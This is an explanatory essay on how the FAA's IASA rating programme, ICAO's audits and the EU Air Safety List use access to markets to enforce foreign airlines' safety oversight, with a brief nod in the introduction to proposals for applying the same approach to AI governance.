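# Market access as enforcement of aviation safety standards: the FAA's IASA programme, the EU Air Safety List and the case for an AI equivalent

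## Who answers for the safety of a foreign airline

An airline that flies abroad carries safety certificates from its home government, and the countries it flies to mostly accept them. This works as long as the home government oversees safety properly by making aviation rules, licensing the people and companies that fly, inspecting them and correcting any faults. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the common standards, audits this oversight but cannot punish a state for doing it badly. The United States and the European Union partly fill that gap by restricting access to their markets. The United States rates foreign aviation regulators and freezes the growth of airlines from countries that fail, while the European Union bans unsafe airlines, sometimes every airline that a country certifies. Some writers on AI governance now propose making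 market access depend on countries' oversight of AI in a similar way.

A passenger in New York who boards a jet belonging to an airline from a small country relies mainly on foreign regulators for the flight's safety. The civil aviation authority, or national regulator, of the airline's home country examined the airline's operations and maintenance and gave it an air operator certificate, the permit to carry paying passengers. The country that registered the jet issued its certificate of airworthiness, and if the jet is leased, that may be a third country. An American inspector may have looked the aircraft over at the airport, but American officials did not license the pilots or certify the jet.

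### The division of labour in the Chicago Convention

Governments agreed on this arrangement in Chicago in December 1944, and their treaty came into force in April 1947. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) contains the treaty with its later amendments. Five of the treaty's articles divide responsibility for safety among governments.

Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, an airline may run a scheduled international service into a state only with that state's permission and on the terms of that permission. Article 5 is more lenient on unscheduled flights, although a state may still set conditions when they pick up or set down paying passengers. A foreign airline therefore has no general right to sell tickets to New York, only the rights the American government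 has granted it.

Under Article 37, the member states promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts international standards for them to follow. ICAO publishes these standards in annexes to the Convention. The most relevant here are Annex 1 on licensing personnel, Annex 6 on operating aircraft and Annex 8 on airworthiness.

Under Article 38, a state that finds an ICAO standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO at once. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that won't follow the change has sixty days to report the difference. The US Federal Aviation Administration's description of its rating programme, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, calls ICAO standards "presumptively binding" because they bind a state that has not given notice. But only just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for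 finding and reporting differences, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024. A state that has reported no differences may comply with the standards, or may never have compared its rules with them.

The rest of this subject depends on Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the country of registration. Without this duty, a long-haul pilot would need a licence from every country on the route. The duty applies only if the requirements behind the certificate or licence meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. If they do not, the destination state may reject it without waiting for an ICAO vote or a court judgment. The drafters did not specify who decides whether a country has fallen below the minimum, so in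 practice each destination state decides for itself.

Article 33 is about the *requirements* under which a country issued its certificates. On a narrow reading, other states would have to honour the certificates of a government that copied ICAO's standards into its law but never sent out an inspector.

When an airline leases an aircraft registered in another country, a later amendment, Article 83 bis, allows that country to transfer its safety duties to the airline's country. ICAO found that most states that ratified the amendment have gaps in their laws or agreements that make it unclear which country's authority is responsible for the aircraft.

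### Safety clauses between pairs of governments

Governments negotiate the permission that Article 6 requires, usually two at a time. The resulting treaty, a bilateral air services agreement, sets the terms on which each country's airlines may serve the other. Governments still sign these treaties. In the UK Government's *Air Service Agreement* (2026) with Costa Rica, for example, the two governments describe the agreement as supplementary to the Chicago Convention.

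Such agreements commonly include a safety clause. Under the model text that the FAA quotes, either government may ask for consultations about the standards that the other maintains for crews, aircraft and airline operations. If the other government does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the first may withhold, suspend, revoke or limit permission for the other's airlines to fly, or attach conditions to it. It may also act at once, without consultations, if the other government is not "maintaining and administering" the standards and delay would allow further non-compliance.

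The word "administering" closes a gap in Article 33, because a government with perfect rules but no inspectors maintains standards on paper without administering them. Some agreements go further. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Aviation safety Clause in Contracts*, a collection of treaty and contract wording, gives one side grounds to conclude that an aircraft falls below the minimum if the other side's airline refuses a ramp inspection (a check of a parked aircraft).

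The model text has a separate article for an individual airline that breaks the host country's laws. Under the safety clause, an airline can lose its routes because its regulator has failed, even if the airline itself is well run. The clause is formally reciprocal, so a small country could use the same wording to suspend American carriers. But it would be closing a small market, and the American government would have much less reason to care.

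### What a working oversight system needs

To decide whether a government administers its standards, an assessor needs to know what that work involves. ICAO lists eight critical elements of it in Annex 19 to the Convention. The simple examples below are for an imaginary country with one airline and ten jets, and the percentages come from the same ICAO report.

1. Primary aviation legislation. Parliament passes an aviation law that gives inspectors the right to enter the airline's hangar and read its maintenance records.
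2. Specific operating regulations. The authority writes the detailed rules, such as how long a pilot may fly before resting, and revises them when ICAO changes a standard.
3. State system and functions. The country has an aviation authority with enough money and people, and the airline can't empty it by offering the inspectors double their pay. In 45 per cent of states the government does not ensure that its authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff.
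4. Qualified technical personnel. The inspector who examines the jets has had training for that work, and regular refreshers. More than 55 per cent of states have not fully carried out training plans for the staff who oversee flight operations.
5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information. Inspectors work from an up-to-date checklist, so that two of them looking at the same worn brake reach the same verdict.
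6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval. The airline proves that it meets the rules before it gets its certificate. Close to 30 per cent of states lack detailed procedures to make sure of this.
7. Surveillance. Inspectors keep coming back after the airline has its certificate, sometimes unannounced.
8. Resolution of safety issues. An inspector finds a cracked part, and the authority sets a deadline, checks the repair and fines or grounds the airline if nothing happens. Roughly 40 per cent of states have yet to put procedures for such graduated penalties into effect.

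A state sets up the first five elements and puts them into practice through the last three. ICAO calls the two groups "establishment" and "implementation". A poor country can make quick progress on establishment by borrowing another state's regulations. Suspending the national airline's certificate is harder, especially where the government owns the airline.

### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO has checked its members against the eight critical elements since 1999, through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The auditors examine the government's work and do not audit airlines. They use a standard set of protocol questions, each tied to one critical element and one of eight technical areas, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation. The edition that applied from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. The state has to show evidence, and if it is insufficient, the auditors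 issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory".

The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is simple arithmetic:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If all 790 questions applied to a state and it satisfied 543 of them, it would score 68.7 per cent. That is about the global average at the end of 2024, up from 62.5 per cent ten years earlier. Every question counts equally, so a state can get a respectable score despite failing on something vital. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, those that significantly affect operational safety.

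According to ICAO, states averaged 78.3 per cent on the legislation element and 57.1 per cent on resolving safety issues. Governments have improved much more at training inspectors than at getting faults fixed. Over ten years, the score for qualified staff rose by almost fifteen points, while the score for resolving safety issues rose by two.

A country's score can change quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, a trade-news report, gives Nigeria's score as 70.12 per cent in its 2023 audit and 91.45 per cent after ICAO's auditors returned in April 2026. That is real progress, but the 2026 visit was a validation mission, in which auditors check whether a state has corrected earlier findings and do not re-examine the whole system. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years, it counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by 20.8 points on average, and 39 in which it fell,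 by 15.3. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits improve oversight. They may, but many scores fell, and there is no group of unaudited states to compare with.

By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, all but Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. In 2025 it carried out 20 activities under the programme and recorded 7 postponements, according to the programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026). It recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. At 20 activities a year, visiting every member once would take nearly ten years, so a state's public score may describe its regulator as it was many years ago. Serkan Simitcioglu, the deputy director who now runs the monitoring work, said in the same issue that ICAO needs to explore time limits for old audit results, though it has decided nothing yet.

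### Publishing a finding and closing a market

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". It uses the term when a state lets the holder of a certificate or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might issue an airline's operator certificate without checking that the airline can maintain its aircraft, and then leave the certificate in force. The finding means that the state's oversight is too weak to establish whether an airline is safe, and ICAO warns against treating it as proof that a particular airline is dangerous.

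Rich countries go through the same process. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that an audit of the FAA had raised no significant safety concerns, while American lawmakers were criticising the agency over its oversight of Boeing.

ICAO shares the technical details of a significant safety concern with all its members, and the state concerned promises to report on how it is fixing the problem. The public sees only a notice that the concern exists and the state's scores by technical area, which ICAO publishes in an online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO had to persuade states to accept even this much disclosure. *ICAO publishes safety 'white-list' of aviation states*, an older FlightGlobal news story, reports that more than 140 of ICAO's then 190 members had agreed to let it publish safety information about them.

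ICAO can do little on its own beyond publication. *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, published by the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC) in May 2021, explains that ICAO is not a global regulator and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route. It appeared days after Belarus had reportedly diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk, where the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich was taken off the plane. ICAO expressed strong concern and called an urgent meeting of its Council, while European Union leaders announced economic sanctions and plans to ban Belarusian airlines from European airspace and airports. The dispute was over a forced landing, but ICAO has no greater powers when the problem is poor safety oversight.

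The Convention's chapter on disputes and default lets the Council rule on a disagreement between states, and members must then keep out any airline that defies the final decision. But a state has to bring the case, so a low audit score alone does not start the process.

The weakness is deliberate, because the governments that wrote the Convention wanted to keep control of their own airspace and their own regulators. ICAO still describes carrying out its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". The same sovereignty gives the destination state its power. ICAO circulates significant safety concerns so that other members can take whatever action they think necessary, and Article 6 already lets those members grant or withhold the permission a foreign airline needs.

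## How the United States rates foreign aviation regulators

ICAO leaves it to each destination country to act on poor oversight, and the United States does so through the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme. Inspectors from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, visit a foreign civil aviation authority, compare its work with ICAO's standards and place the country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country may apply for new routes to the United States. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights but can't add new ones.

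### From a crash on Long Island to a public list

In January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel on its way into New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA then began designing a programme to check whether foreign authorities, rather than individual airlines, were following ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), an internal order, inspectors first visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. After this trial, the FAA formally established the programme in August 1992.

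The FAA began publishing its ratings in September 1994, using three grades. In the early results, two-thirds of the authorities fell short of their duties under the Chicago Convention. In October 1995 the US Department of Transportation explained how it would treat requests for more routes from airlines whose regulators had one of the lower two grades, "conditional" and "unacceptable". A foreign airline flying its own aircraft to the United States on a regular service needs permission from both agencies. The department grants economic authority, which is the right to sell the flights, and the FAA issues operations specifications, which set the safety conditions for flying them.

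In May 2000 the FAA merged the two lowest ratings, leaving the current Category 1 and Category 2. In March 2013 it began removing countries with outdated ratings from the list.

In September 2022 the FAA published its most detailed account of the programme in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, and tightened several rules. On 16 August 2024 it suspended the 2022 policy after receiving "inquiries and questions" about it, and confirmed that the 2013 policy "remains active". It proposed milder changes the same day and gave the public a month to comment, but does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The 2022 text is still a useful guide to how an assessment runs, because much of it only described existing practice.

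For most of its history the programme ran on policy statements that the FAA could rewrite itself. In May 2024 Congress gave it a more specific legal basis in *Public Law 118–63* (2024), the act renewing the FAA's powers. The relevant provision is now section 44747 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. It requires the FAA to assess, "on a regular basis", any country whose airlines fly to the United States, want to fly there, or carry or seek to carry an American airline's code. The FAA may also assess other countries as it sees fit. It must consult the Secretary of Transportation and the Secretary of State, which gives American diplomats a formal role in safety assessments.

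### What triggers an assessment

The FAA assesses an unrated country's aviation authority only after an airline from that country asks the Department of Transportation for permission to fly its own aircraft to the United States or to share codes with an American airline. A code-share lets one airline sell seats under its own flight code on a flight that another airline operates. The FAA began requiring an application because many governments were asking for an assessment before they had an airline, or before their airline had a suitable aircraft.

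Latvia passed its assessment in July 2023 (FAA, *Latvia Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating*, 2023). The FAA had finished a five-day audit in Kazakhstan by 1 October 2026 (Comoglio, *FAA Completes Safety Audit Of Kazakhstan Aviation System*, 2026). A Category 1 rating would open the way for Air Astana, the country's flag carrier, to fly to American cities.

A country that already has a Category 1 rating can face a reassessment at any time. The FAA reviews every country on its list at least once a year, and again whenever it receives new safety information, to decide which ones pose the highest risk to American passengers and airspace. It sorts the risk factors into five groups:

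- Economic authority: whether the country's airlines fly to the United States or share codes with American airlines, or have new permission to do so.
- Governance and safety culture: whether the authority contracts out its oversight work, leaves known problems unresolved or attracts complaints, and whether its airlines lease out aircraft with crews to airlines in other countries.
- IASA information: how long ago the FAA last assessed the country, and any other sign that its rating is out of date.
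- ICAO requirements: bad results in ICAO's audits, failure to carry out promised corrections, and audit results more than two years old.
- The FAA's own information: results of ramp inspections, complaints from other regulators, problems at FAA-approved companies in the country and inquiries from Congress.

The 2022 policy contains no weights or thresholds, so a foreign regulator can't calculate how close it is to a visit. Some of the factors measure how little the FAA knows about a country rather than whether its oversight has deteriorated. ICAO audits so few countries a year that most will have results more than two years old. Being selected for reassessment is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong.

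Under the 2022 policy, the FAA could warn a Category 1 country informally before starting the formal process. If the two regulators resolved the concern through discussion, the FAA would not do an assessment. That procedure is now suspended along with the rest of the policy, but the FAA said in its 2024 proposal that it may still tell a foreign authority about a safety concern so the authority can address it immediately.

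### From the checklist to the verdict

Before a visit, the FAA asks the foreign authority to fill in a checklist of ICAO standards, arranged under the eight critical elements of safety oversight. Completing it is voluntary, but an authority that skips it loses a chance to find its own gaps before the FAA does.

The visit usually takes a week. Under the active policy, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the team consists of a leader and at least one expert each in flight operations, maintenance and aviation law. Each expert works through the checklist with local officials and examines a sample of records. For example, if the law requires inspectors to check every airline's maintenance base once a year, the maintenance expert might ask for the last few inspection reports and look at what was done about the faults they list. The team follows up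 where it sees a weakness.

The inspectors normally also visit one or more airlines, but only to see how the authority oversees them. The assessment does not cover airports, air traffic control, security or the airlines' own compliance.

A country gets Category 1 only if it meets the ICAO standards for all eight elements, and failing one is enough for Category 2. ICAO's percentage score has no such rule, so a country could satisfy 90 per cent of the audit questions and still get Category 2 from the FAA if its failures were concentrated in one element, such as the surveillance of airlines. The FAA's method prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a serious weakness, but it also puts a country with one faulty element in the same category as a country with hardly any oversight.

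The FAA's 2013 policy allows it to use other reliable information about a country's compliance to supplement an on-site assessment or replace it.

After a visit, the FAA gives the foreign authority its findings and sends the result through diplomatic cables. If there are no findings, the country gets or keeps Category 1. Otherwise, the authority has time to correct the problems and send evidence. The two regulators then hold "final discussions", where they review every finding, record whether it is open or closed, and sign the record. The FAA assigns the rating only after these discussions.

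Between the visit and the rating, a government has a strong reason to act, because it knows what is wrong and can still avoid the penalty. Mexico was at this stage in October 2026, with 21 findings to resolve before a decision due in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

A short interval may not give the regulator enough time to hire inspectors or change a regulation, but during a long one airlines may keep expanding under a regulator that the FAA has already found deficient. Under its 2024 proposal, the FAA would wait at least 15 days after delivering its written findings before holding the final discussions. It would have to request and begin them within 90 days of notifying the regulator of its noncompliance, but would have no deadline for finishing them.

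A country in Category 2 can ask for a reassessment when it thinks it is ready. It can support the request with a corrective action plan, which lists each fault and the steps taken to fix it. Under the suspended 2022 policy, the FAA would supply the plan and hold a video meeting to agree deadlines. If the country wanted American experts to help carry out the plan, the two governments would first need to sign an agreement. The rating does not expire while the country's airlines still fly to the United States, so a country that does nothing stays in Category 2.

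### What Category 2 forbids

The penalty depends on whether the country's airlines were already flying to the United States when the FAA assessed it. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* allows existing flights to continue at current levels under "heightened FAA surveillance", but prohibits any expansion or change to them. Airlines from a country with no existing flights may not start any. These rules date from May 2000, when the FAA merged the lower grades (Federal Register, 2000).

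FAA inspectors write the limits into each airline's operations specifications. The current template is in an FAA staff notice, *OpSpec A008, IASA Category 2 Operational Restrictions* (2025). The inspector lists the airline's scheduled routes, airport by airport, and the number of flights allowed on each. For charter flights, the inspector limits the number of flight segments, counting a return trip as two. Flights that only cross American airspace, refuelling stops and emergency landings do not count towards the limits.

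Suppose an airline flies once a day from its capital to Miami, using two Boeing 737s, when the FAA puts its country in Category 2. The airline may keep flying once a day, but it may not add flights, start a service to Orlando or bring a third aircraft onto the route. To replace either jet, it needs written approval from the FAA's head office, which will normally agree only to an aircraft of the same model and configuration, typically to cover for maintenance. The airline also can't get FAA permission for new procedures, such as landing in very poor visibility, if they depend on approval from its own regulator. Over time the restriction on aircraft could hurt more than the cap on flights, because the airline can't put newer or larger jets on its American routes.

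Despite the freeze, the airline may offer new flights if it hires both the aircraft and the crew, an arrangement known as a wet lease, from an American airline or from an airline in a Category 1 country that already has permission to fly to the United States. This fits the programme's purpose because a regulator that meets ICAO's standards oversees the airline that flies the passengers. Wet leasing is also likely to be an expensive way to grow.

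The other main loss from a downgrade is code-sharing. Under the definitions the FAA summarised in 2024, airlines from Category 1 countries may carry US airlines' codes if the FAA and the Department of Transportation approve. Airlines from a country that falls to Category 2 lose that option and face restrictions on carrying US codes even on flights that don't serve the United States. They can lose revenue as a result, because code-shares bring in passengers who book through the US partner. Code-shares also give the US partner a commercial interest in the foreign regulator's performance.

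A Category 2 rating also affects maintenance companies. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, the FAA may not approve new applications for repair station certificates from companies located or headquartered in a Category 2 country. These companies can still renew certificates they already hold.

A Category 2 rating does not restrict a country's domestic flights or its flights to countries other than the United States. Bangladesh's rating has no legal effect on an American tourist who flies there through Dubai and then takes a local airline. The FAA admitted in 2022 that the public misunderstood how much of a country's aviation the agency was overseeing.

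Allowing existing flights to continue is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. If the FAA can't rely on a regulator to oversee an eighth weekly flight, it has no obvious reason to rely on it for the first seven. Closer surveillance helps somewhat, but an inspector checking a parked jet will find a worn tyre more easily than a gap in the pilots' training records. The freeze makes more sense as pressure on the foreign government. Passengers keep their existing bookings, but the airline falls further behind its competitors every year that the government delays reform. The FAA can go further if the regulator does not correct its deficiencies in a reasonable time. According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, an aviation safety reference article, it can then recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke the airlines' economic authority.

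### Freezing growth before a verdict

The most disputable change in the 2022 policy was to impose part of this penalty while a country was still in Category 1 and before any inspector had arrived. As soon as the FAA notified the country that it had safety concerns and would reassess it, the country's airlines could not expand their US flights or code-shares beyond current levels. The FAA would also stop accepting technical approvals from the country's aviation authority under any bilateral aviation safety agreement, a treaty that lets two regulators rely on each other's certification work.

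The same reference article describes an earlier practice of freezing flights at existing levels during consultations, after the FAA had already identified deficiencies. Under the 2022 policy, a risk analysis would be enough to justify a freeze.

The FAA argued that the early freeze would protect passengers while it investigated and would free the process from outside pressure to delay. This argument has some merit, because an airline that can expand until the verdict benefits from each month its government prolongs the discussions, and it might rush to add routes before a downgrade freezes its schedule. An early freeze gives the airline a reason to want a quick verdict.

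An early freeze would restrict some airlines whose regulators go on to pass the reassessment. India's previous reassessment, for example, began with a visit in October 2021 and ended in April 2023 with India keeping Category 1. An early freeze would have stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States for more than 17 months.

In 2024 the FAA proposed replacing the automatic freeze with a label. A country facing reassessment would appear on the public list as "Category 1*", and the FAA would explain that the asterisk did not mean it had conclusively found a safety risk. Passengers and airlines might still treat the label as a warning. The FAA could still limit flights immediately if it knew of a specific danger.

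| | 2013 policy (active) | 2022 policy (suspended) | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American flights after notice of a reassessment | No automatic limit stated | Frozen at current levels | No automatic limit, but the rating becomes Category 1* |
| Time before an inactive country leaves the list | Four years | Two years | Two years |
| Corrective action plan after a downgrade | None mentioned | FAA supplies the plan and sets deadlines with the country | FAA supplies an outline for the country to complete |

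### Why the FAA rates countries, and what no rating means

The FAA rates foreign governments rather than inspecting their airlines one by one, partly because the Chicago Convention makes governments responsible for certification. It also does so because an airline's condition can change within months of an inspection, and local inspectors who visit regularly are best placed to notice. If those inspectors are competent, the FAA can rely on their work for every airline in the country, including airlines founded later. Otherwise, the FAA can infer little from an airline's good inspection about how it will be operating next year.

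Rating the country also puts pressure on the government, which is the only body that can pass an aviation law or pay inspectors properly. The drawback is that a careful airline can't win an exemption by proving it is safe. The FAA also checks individual airlines through operations specifications, ramp inspections and audits of code-share partners, but good results don't remove the country's Category 2 rating.

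Many countries have no rating, which is different from a failing grade and may only mean that none of their airlines has tried to enter the American market. Under the 2013 policy, the FAA also removes a country from the list for inactivity if for four years none of its airlines has flown to the United States or shared codes with an American airline, and its aviation authority has had no significant dealings with the FAA. The FAA must notify the authority before removing the country.

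Commercially, though, a country that has left the list is in much the same position as a Category 2 country with no existing flights. Its airlines can't fly their own aircraft to the United States or carry US airlines' flight codes until the FAA completes a full assessment. A high ICAO score does not substitute for an American rating. Nigeria, whose ICAO score rose above 91 per cent in 2026, was not on the FAA's April 2025 list, and neither was Indonesia.

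In 2022 the FAA itself argued that four years is too long, because its information about a country becomes unreliable after two years without regular contact. Keeping an old Category 1 rating on the list could give travellers a false sense of safety, while an old Category 2 rating could penalise a country for faults it has since corrected. The 2022 policy is suspended, so the four-year rule still applies.

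### The current list and India's reassessment

The latest published list, which the FAA dated 18 April 2025, has four entries in Category 2:

- Bangladesh
- the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, which serves Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines
- Russia
- Venezuela

The Eastern Caribbean states share one authority and therefore one rating, so none of them can regain Category 1 by improving alone. ICAO had not audited Dominica by the end of 2024, but the FAA had rated it through the shared authority.

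In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) reported that the FAA had last updated its results page on 23 April 2025. A country's entry may therefore not reflect anything the FAA has learned since then.

The FAA downgraded India to Category 2 in January 2014, which limited how Indian airlines could expand or change their American services. India regained Category 1 in 2015 after a reassessment and a follow-up visit. The FAA returned in October 2021 and held final consultations in April 2022. It reviewed India again that July and September, and confirmed the Category 1 rating on 12 April 2023.

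The next assessment of India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), came after an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. A crash does not by itself put a country in Category 2, because the FAA judges the regulator's work. But it gives inspectors good reason to look closely at how the regulator supervised the airline.

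The DGCA audited IndiGo, Air India, Akasa Air and SpiceJet before the Americans arrived and reported serious findings, according to Hindustan Times' *DGCA finds ‘serious findings in top airlines’ during audit* (2026). The airlines had to respond, and the DGCA could still take action against them. The approaching visit may have prompted the audits, but regulators audit airlines anyway.

The FAA's visit began on 16 November 2026, as Hindustan Times' *US FAA begins 5-day audit of DGCA’s safety oversight system* (2026) reported, and ended on 20 November. According to a Press Trust of India report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), the inspectors concentrated on aircraft operations, airworthiness and personnel licensing, and briefed senior DGCA officials at the end. These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, and EconoTimes found no public FAA notice of the schedule. The final result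 is at least a few months away, and India keeps its Category 1 rating in the meantime.

Air India has the most to lose immediately, because it is the only Indian airline flying directly to the United States, as Prokerala's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026) noted. If India were rated Category 2, Air India could keep those flights but not expand them. IndiGo and the other Indian airlines could not start flights to the United States with their own aircraft, however well they had done in the DGCA's audits.

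## How the European Union bans foreign airlines

When the FAA fails a foreign country's regulator, airlines from that country can keep the American flights they already have. The European Union (EU) can stop an airline's existing flights. The EU Air Safety List names airlines that may not fly to, from or over the EU, and a few that may do so only with certain aircraft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which airlines go on the list, and it can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. Under a law from 2014, non-EU airlines also need a safety permit before they fly to Europe, so the EU can keep an airline out without listing it.

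### Why one list replaced national bans

On 3 January 2004 a Boeing 737 of the Egyptian charter company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea just after taking off from Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had barred the airline in 2002 after safety inspections, but France still admitted it, and the Swiss ban became widely known only after the crash. Egyptian, French and American investigators did not agree on the cause, so the Swiss inspectors had not necessarily found the fault responsible. But passengers in France had bought tickets without being told that Switzerland considered the airline too unsafe to admit.

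In August 2005 another crash, in Venezuela, killed 160 people, most of them from the French island of Martinique. France and Belgium each published a blacklist that month, and the two lists did not match. An airline barred from one country could still land in a neighbouring one, and its passengers could cross the border by train.

In December 2005, the European Parliament and Council replaced this patchwork with *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), which created a single list and obliged every member state to enforce it. In the preamble, they called for common criteria, bans that apply throughout the EU and a list that passengers can see.

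The Commission built the first EU list from the member states' national lists. Each member state had until 16 February 2006 to report the airlines it had banned and its reasons, and the Commission then had a month to decide which of those bans should apply throughout the EU. It adopted the list on 22 March 2006.

A member state can still act alone to ban an airline from its own territory, but only in an emergency or because of a safety problem specific to that country.

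### What counts against an airline

The Commission measures airlines against ICAO's standards, even though the EU's own rules are sometimes stricter, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023). An annex to the regulation sets out the evidence it should consider, in three groups:

- Serious safety deficiencies in the airline. The evidence can come from ramp inspections, from accidents that point to deeper faults, or from another country's ban. The Commission banned Blue Wing Airlines of Suriname in 2010 after bad ramp inspections and two fatal accidents.
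- The airline's inability or unwillingness to fix them. Late or evasive answers count, and so does a weak plan for putting things right. Among the Commission's reasons for the first list, in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 474/2006* (2006), was that Air Bangladesh had failed to answer a German enquiry adequately and in time.
- Failings of the airline's regulator. The Commission looks at ICAO's audits, at whether the regulator cooperates and at whether it can enforce the standards. It also considers the country where the airline's aircraft are registered, if that is a different one.

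The Commission decides each case on its merits, as the annex has no points system or pass mark. The same evidence may lead it to act against one airline or against all the airlines a country certifies. This lets the Commission respond to problems that a formula would miss, but a foreign regulator can't predict how bad its record must be before its airlines lose access.

Other governments' decisions also count as evidence. A ban by a non-EU country counts against an airline if it rests on substantiated deficiencies, and an earlier refusal of any airline from the airline's home country counts against that country's regulator. The Commission also uses information from the FAA. Sharing such information would have helped in the Flash Airlines case, but several governments may rely on the same original inspection, so their bans are not always independent evidence that an airline is unsafe.

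### From evidence to a ban

Most cases begin with information from aircraft inspections or audits of regulators. National inspectors check parked foreign aircraft at European airports under the shared Safety Assessment of Foreign Aircraft programme. Member states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must send the Commission any information that may be relevant to the list, and the Commission must consider at least every three months whether to update it.

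If the evidence points to a problem with oversight, the Commission writes to the foreign regulator and asks for documents, such as its inspectors' training records and the faults they have found at airlines. It then usually holds a technical meeting with the regulator and may send a team of European experts to visit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/660* (2023) sets out the detailed procedure.

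Before banning an airline, the Commission must tell it the main facts against it and give it a chance to respond. The airline can see the documents in its file, reply in writing and put its case in person to the EU Air Safety Committee. The airline's regulator normally appears before the committee as well. A Commission official chairs the committee, which is made up of aviation safety experts from all the member states.

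The committee then votes on the Commission's proposal by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It had backed every decision unanimously up to June 2023, according to the European Commission, and it was unanimous again in 2026. The evidence may have been clear each time, but the Commission may also bring only cases it expects to win, and the voting record excludes cases that never reach a vote.

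Finally, the Commission adopts a regulation with the updated list and an explanation of each decision. The update takes effect the day after publication. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, helps enforce the list by running a system that sends alerts about banned airlines.

These published explanations are more informative than the category number the FAA publishes for an IASA assessment. One of them, for example, describes what a foreign regulator told the committee and why its members did not believe it.

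The committee normally meets only two or three times a year, which is too slow if an airline is an immediate danger, so the Commission can impose a provisional ban before consulting the committee. It can do this only if the airline's flights are evidently likely to pose a serious risk and emergency measures by member states have not solved the problem. Within ten working days the Commission has to put the matter to the committee and then confirm, change, extend or withdraw the ban. The airline still has a right to be heard, although the hearing may have to be quick.

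A member state can act even faster on its own. If inspectors in Milan found a dangerous fault that suggested an airline had stopped maintaining its jets, Italy could ban the airline from Italian territory at once. It would have to inform the Commission immediately and ask it to update the EU list, so that the airline could not move its flights to Munich.

### Full bans, restrictions and country-wide bans

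Annex A of the list names the airlines that are banned entirely, even from flying over the EU without landing. Annex B names those that may fly to the EU under restrictions. In June 2026 these were Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, each limited to specific types of aircraft. A restriction makes sense where an airline has a few modern, well-maintained jets alongside an old fleet that the EU wants to keep out of its airspace.

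Some entries in Annex A ban a single airline, such as Air Zimbabwe. Others ban every airline that a country's regulator has certified, because the Commission has concluded that the regulator can't be relied on to oversee any of them. The Commission explains on its website that a country-wide ban applies even to airlines the list does not name, since it may not know of all of them. A new airline in one of these countries is therefore banned from the start.

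The Commission can exempt individual airlines from a country-wide ban. It bans all Angolan airlines except Heli Malongo and the national carrier, TAAG Angola Airlines. The American programme has no such exemptions.

Many of the listed airlines have never flown to Europe. The Commission lists them partly to warn Europeans who might fly with them elsewhere, for example on a domestic flight in Nepal.

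A banned airline can still sell tickets to Europe if it wet-leases the aircraft and crew from an airline that is not on the list. The hired aircraft can legally be painted in the banned airline's colours. But the regulation stops a banned airline from getting its own aircraft into Europe by leasing them to an airline that has permission to fly there.

The ban covers only commercial flights. A president's official aircraft can still land with diplomatic clearance from the countries on its route.

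### The permit that airlines need first

The list started as a way to exclude airlines after someone had found a problem. A 2014 regulation now also requires every non-EU airline to show that it is safe and get a third-country operator authorisation from EASA before it makes any commercial flight to, from or within the EU.

The permit requirement makes the airline responsible for supplying the evidence. To ban an airline, the Commission has to assemble a case against it, but an airline applying for a permit has to satisfy EASA that it meets international standards, and it fails if its records are missing.

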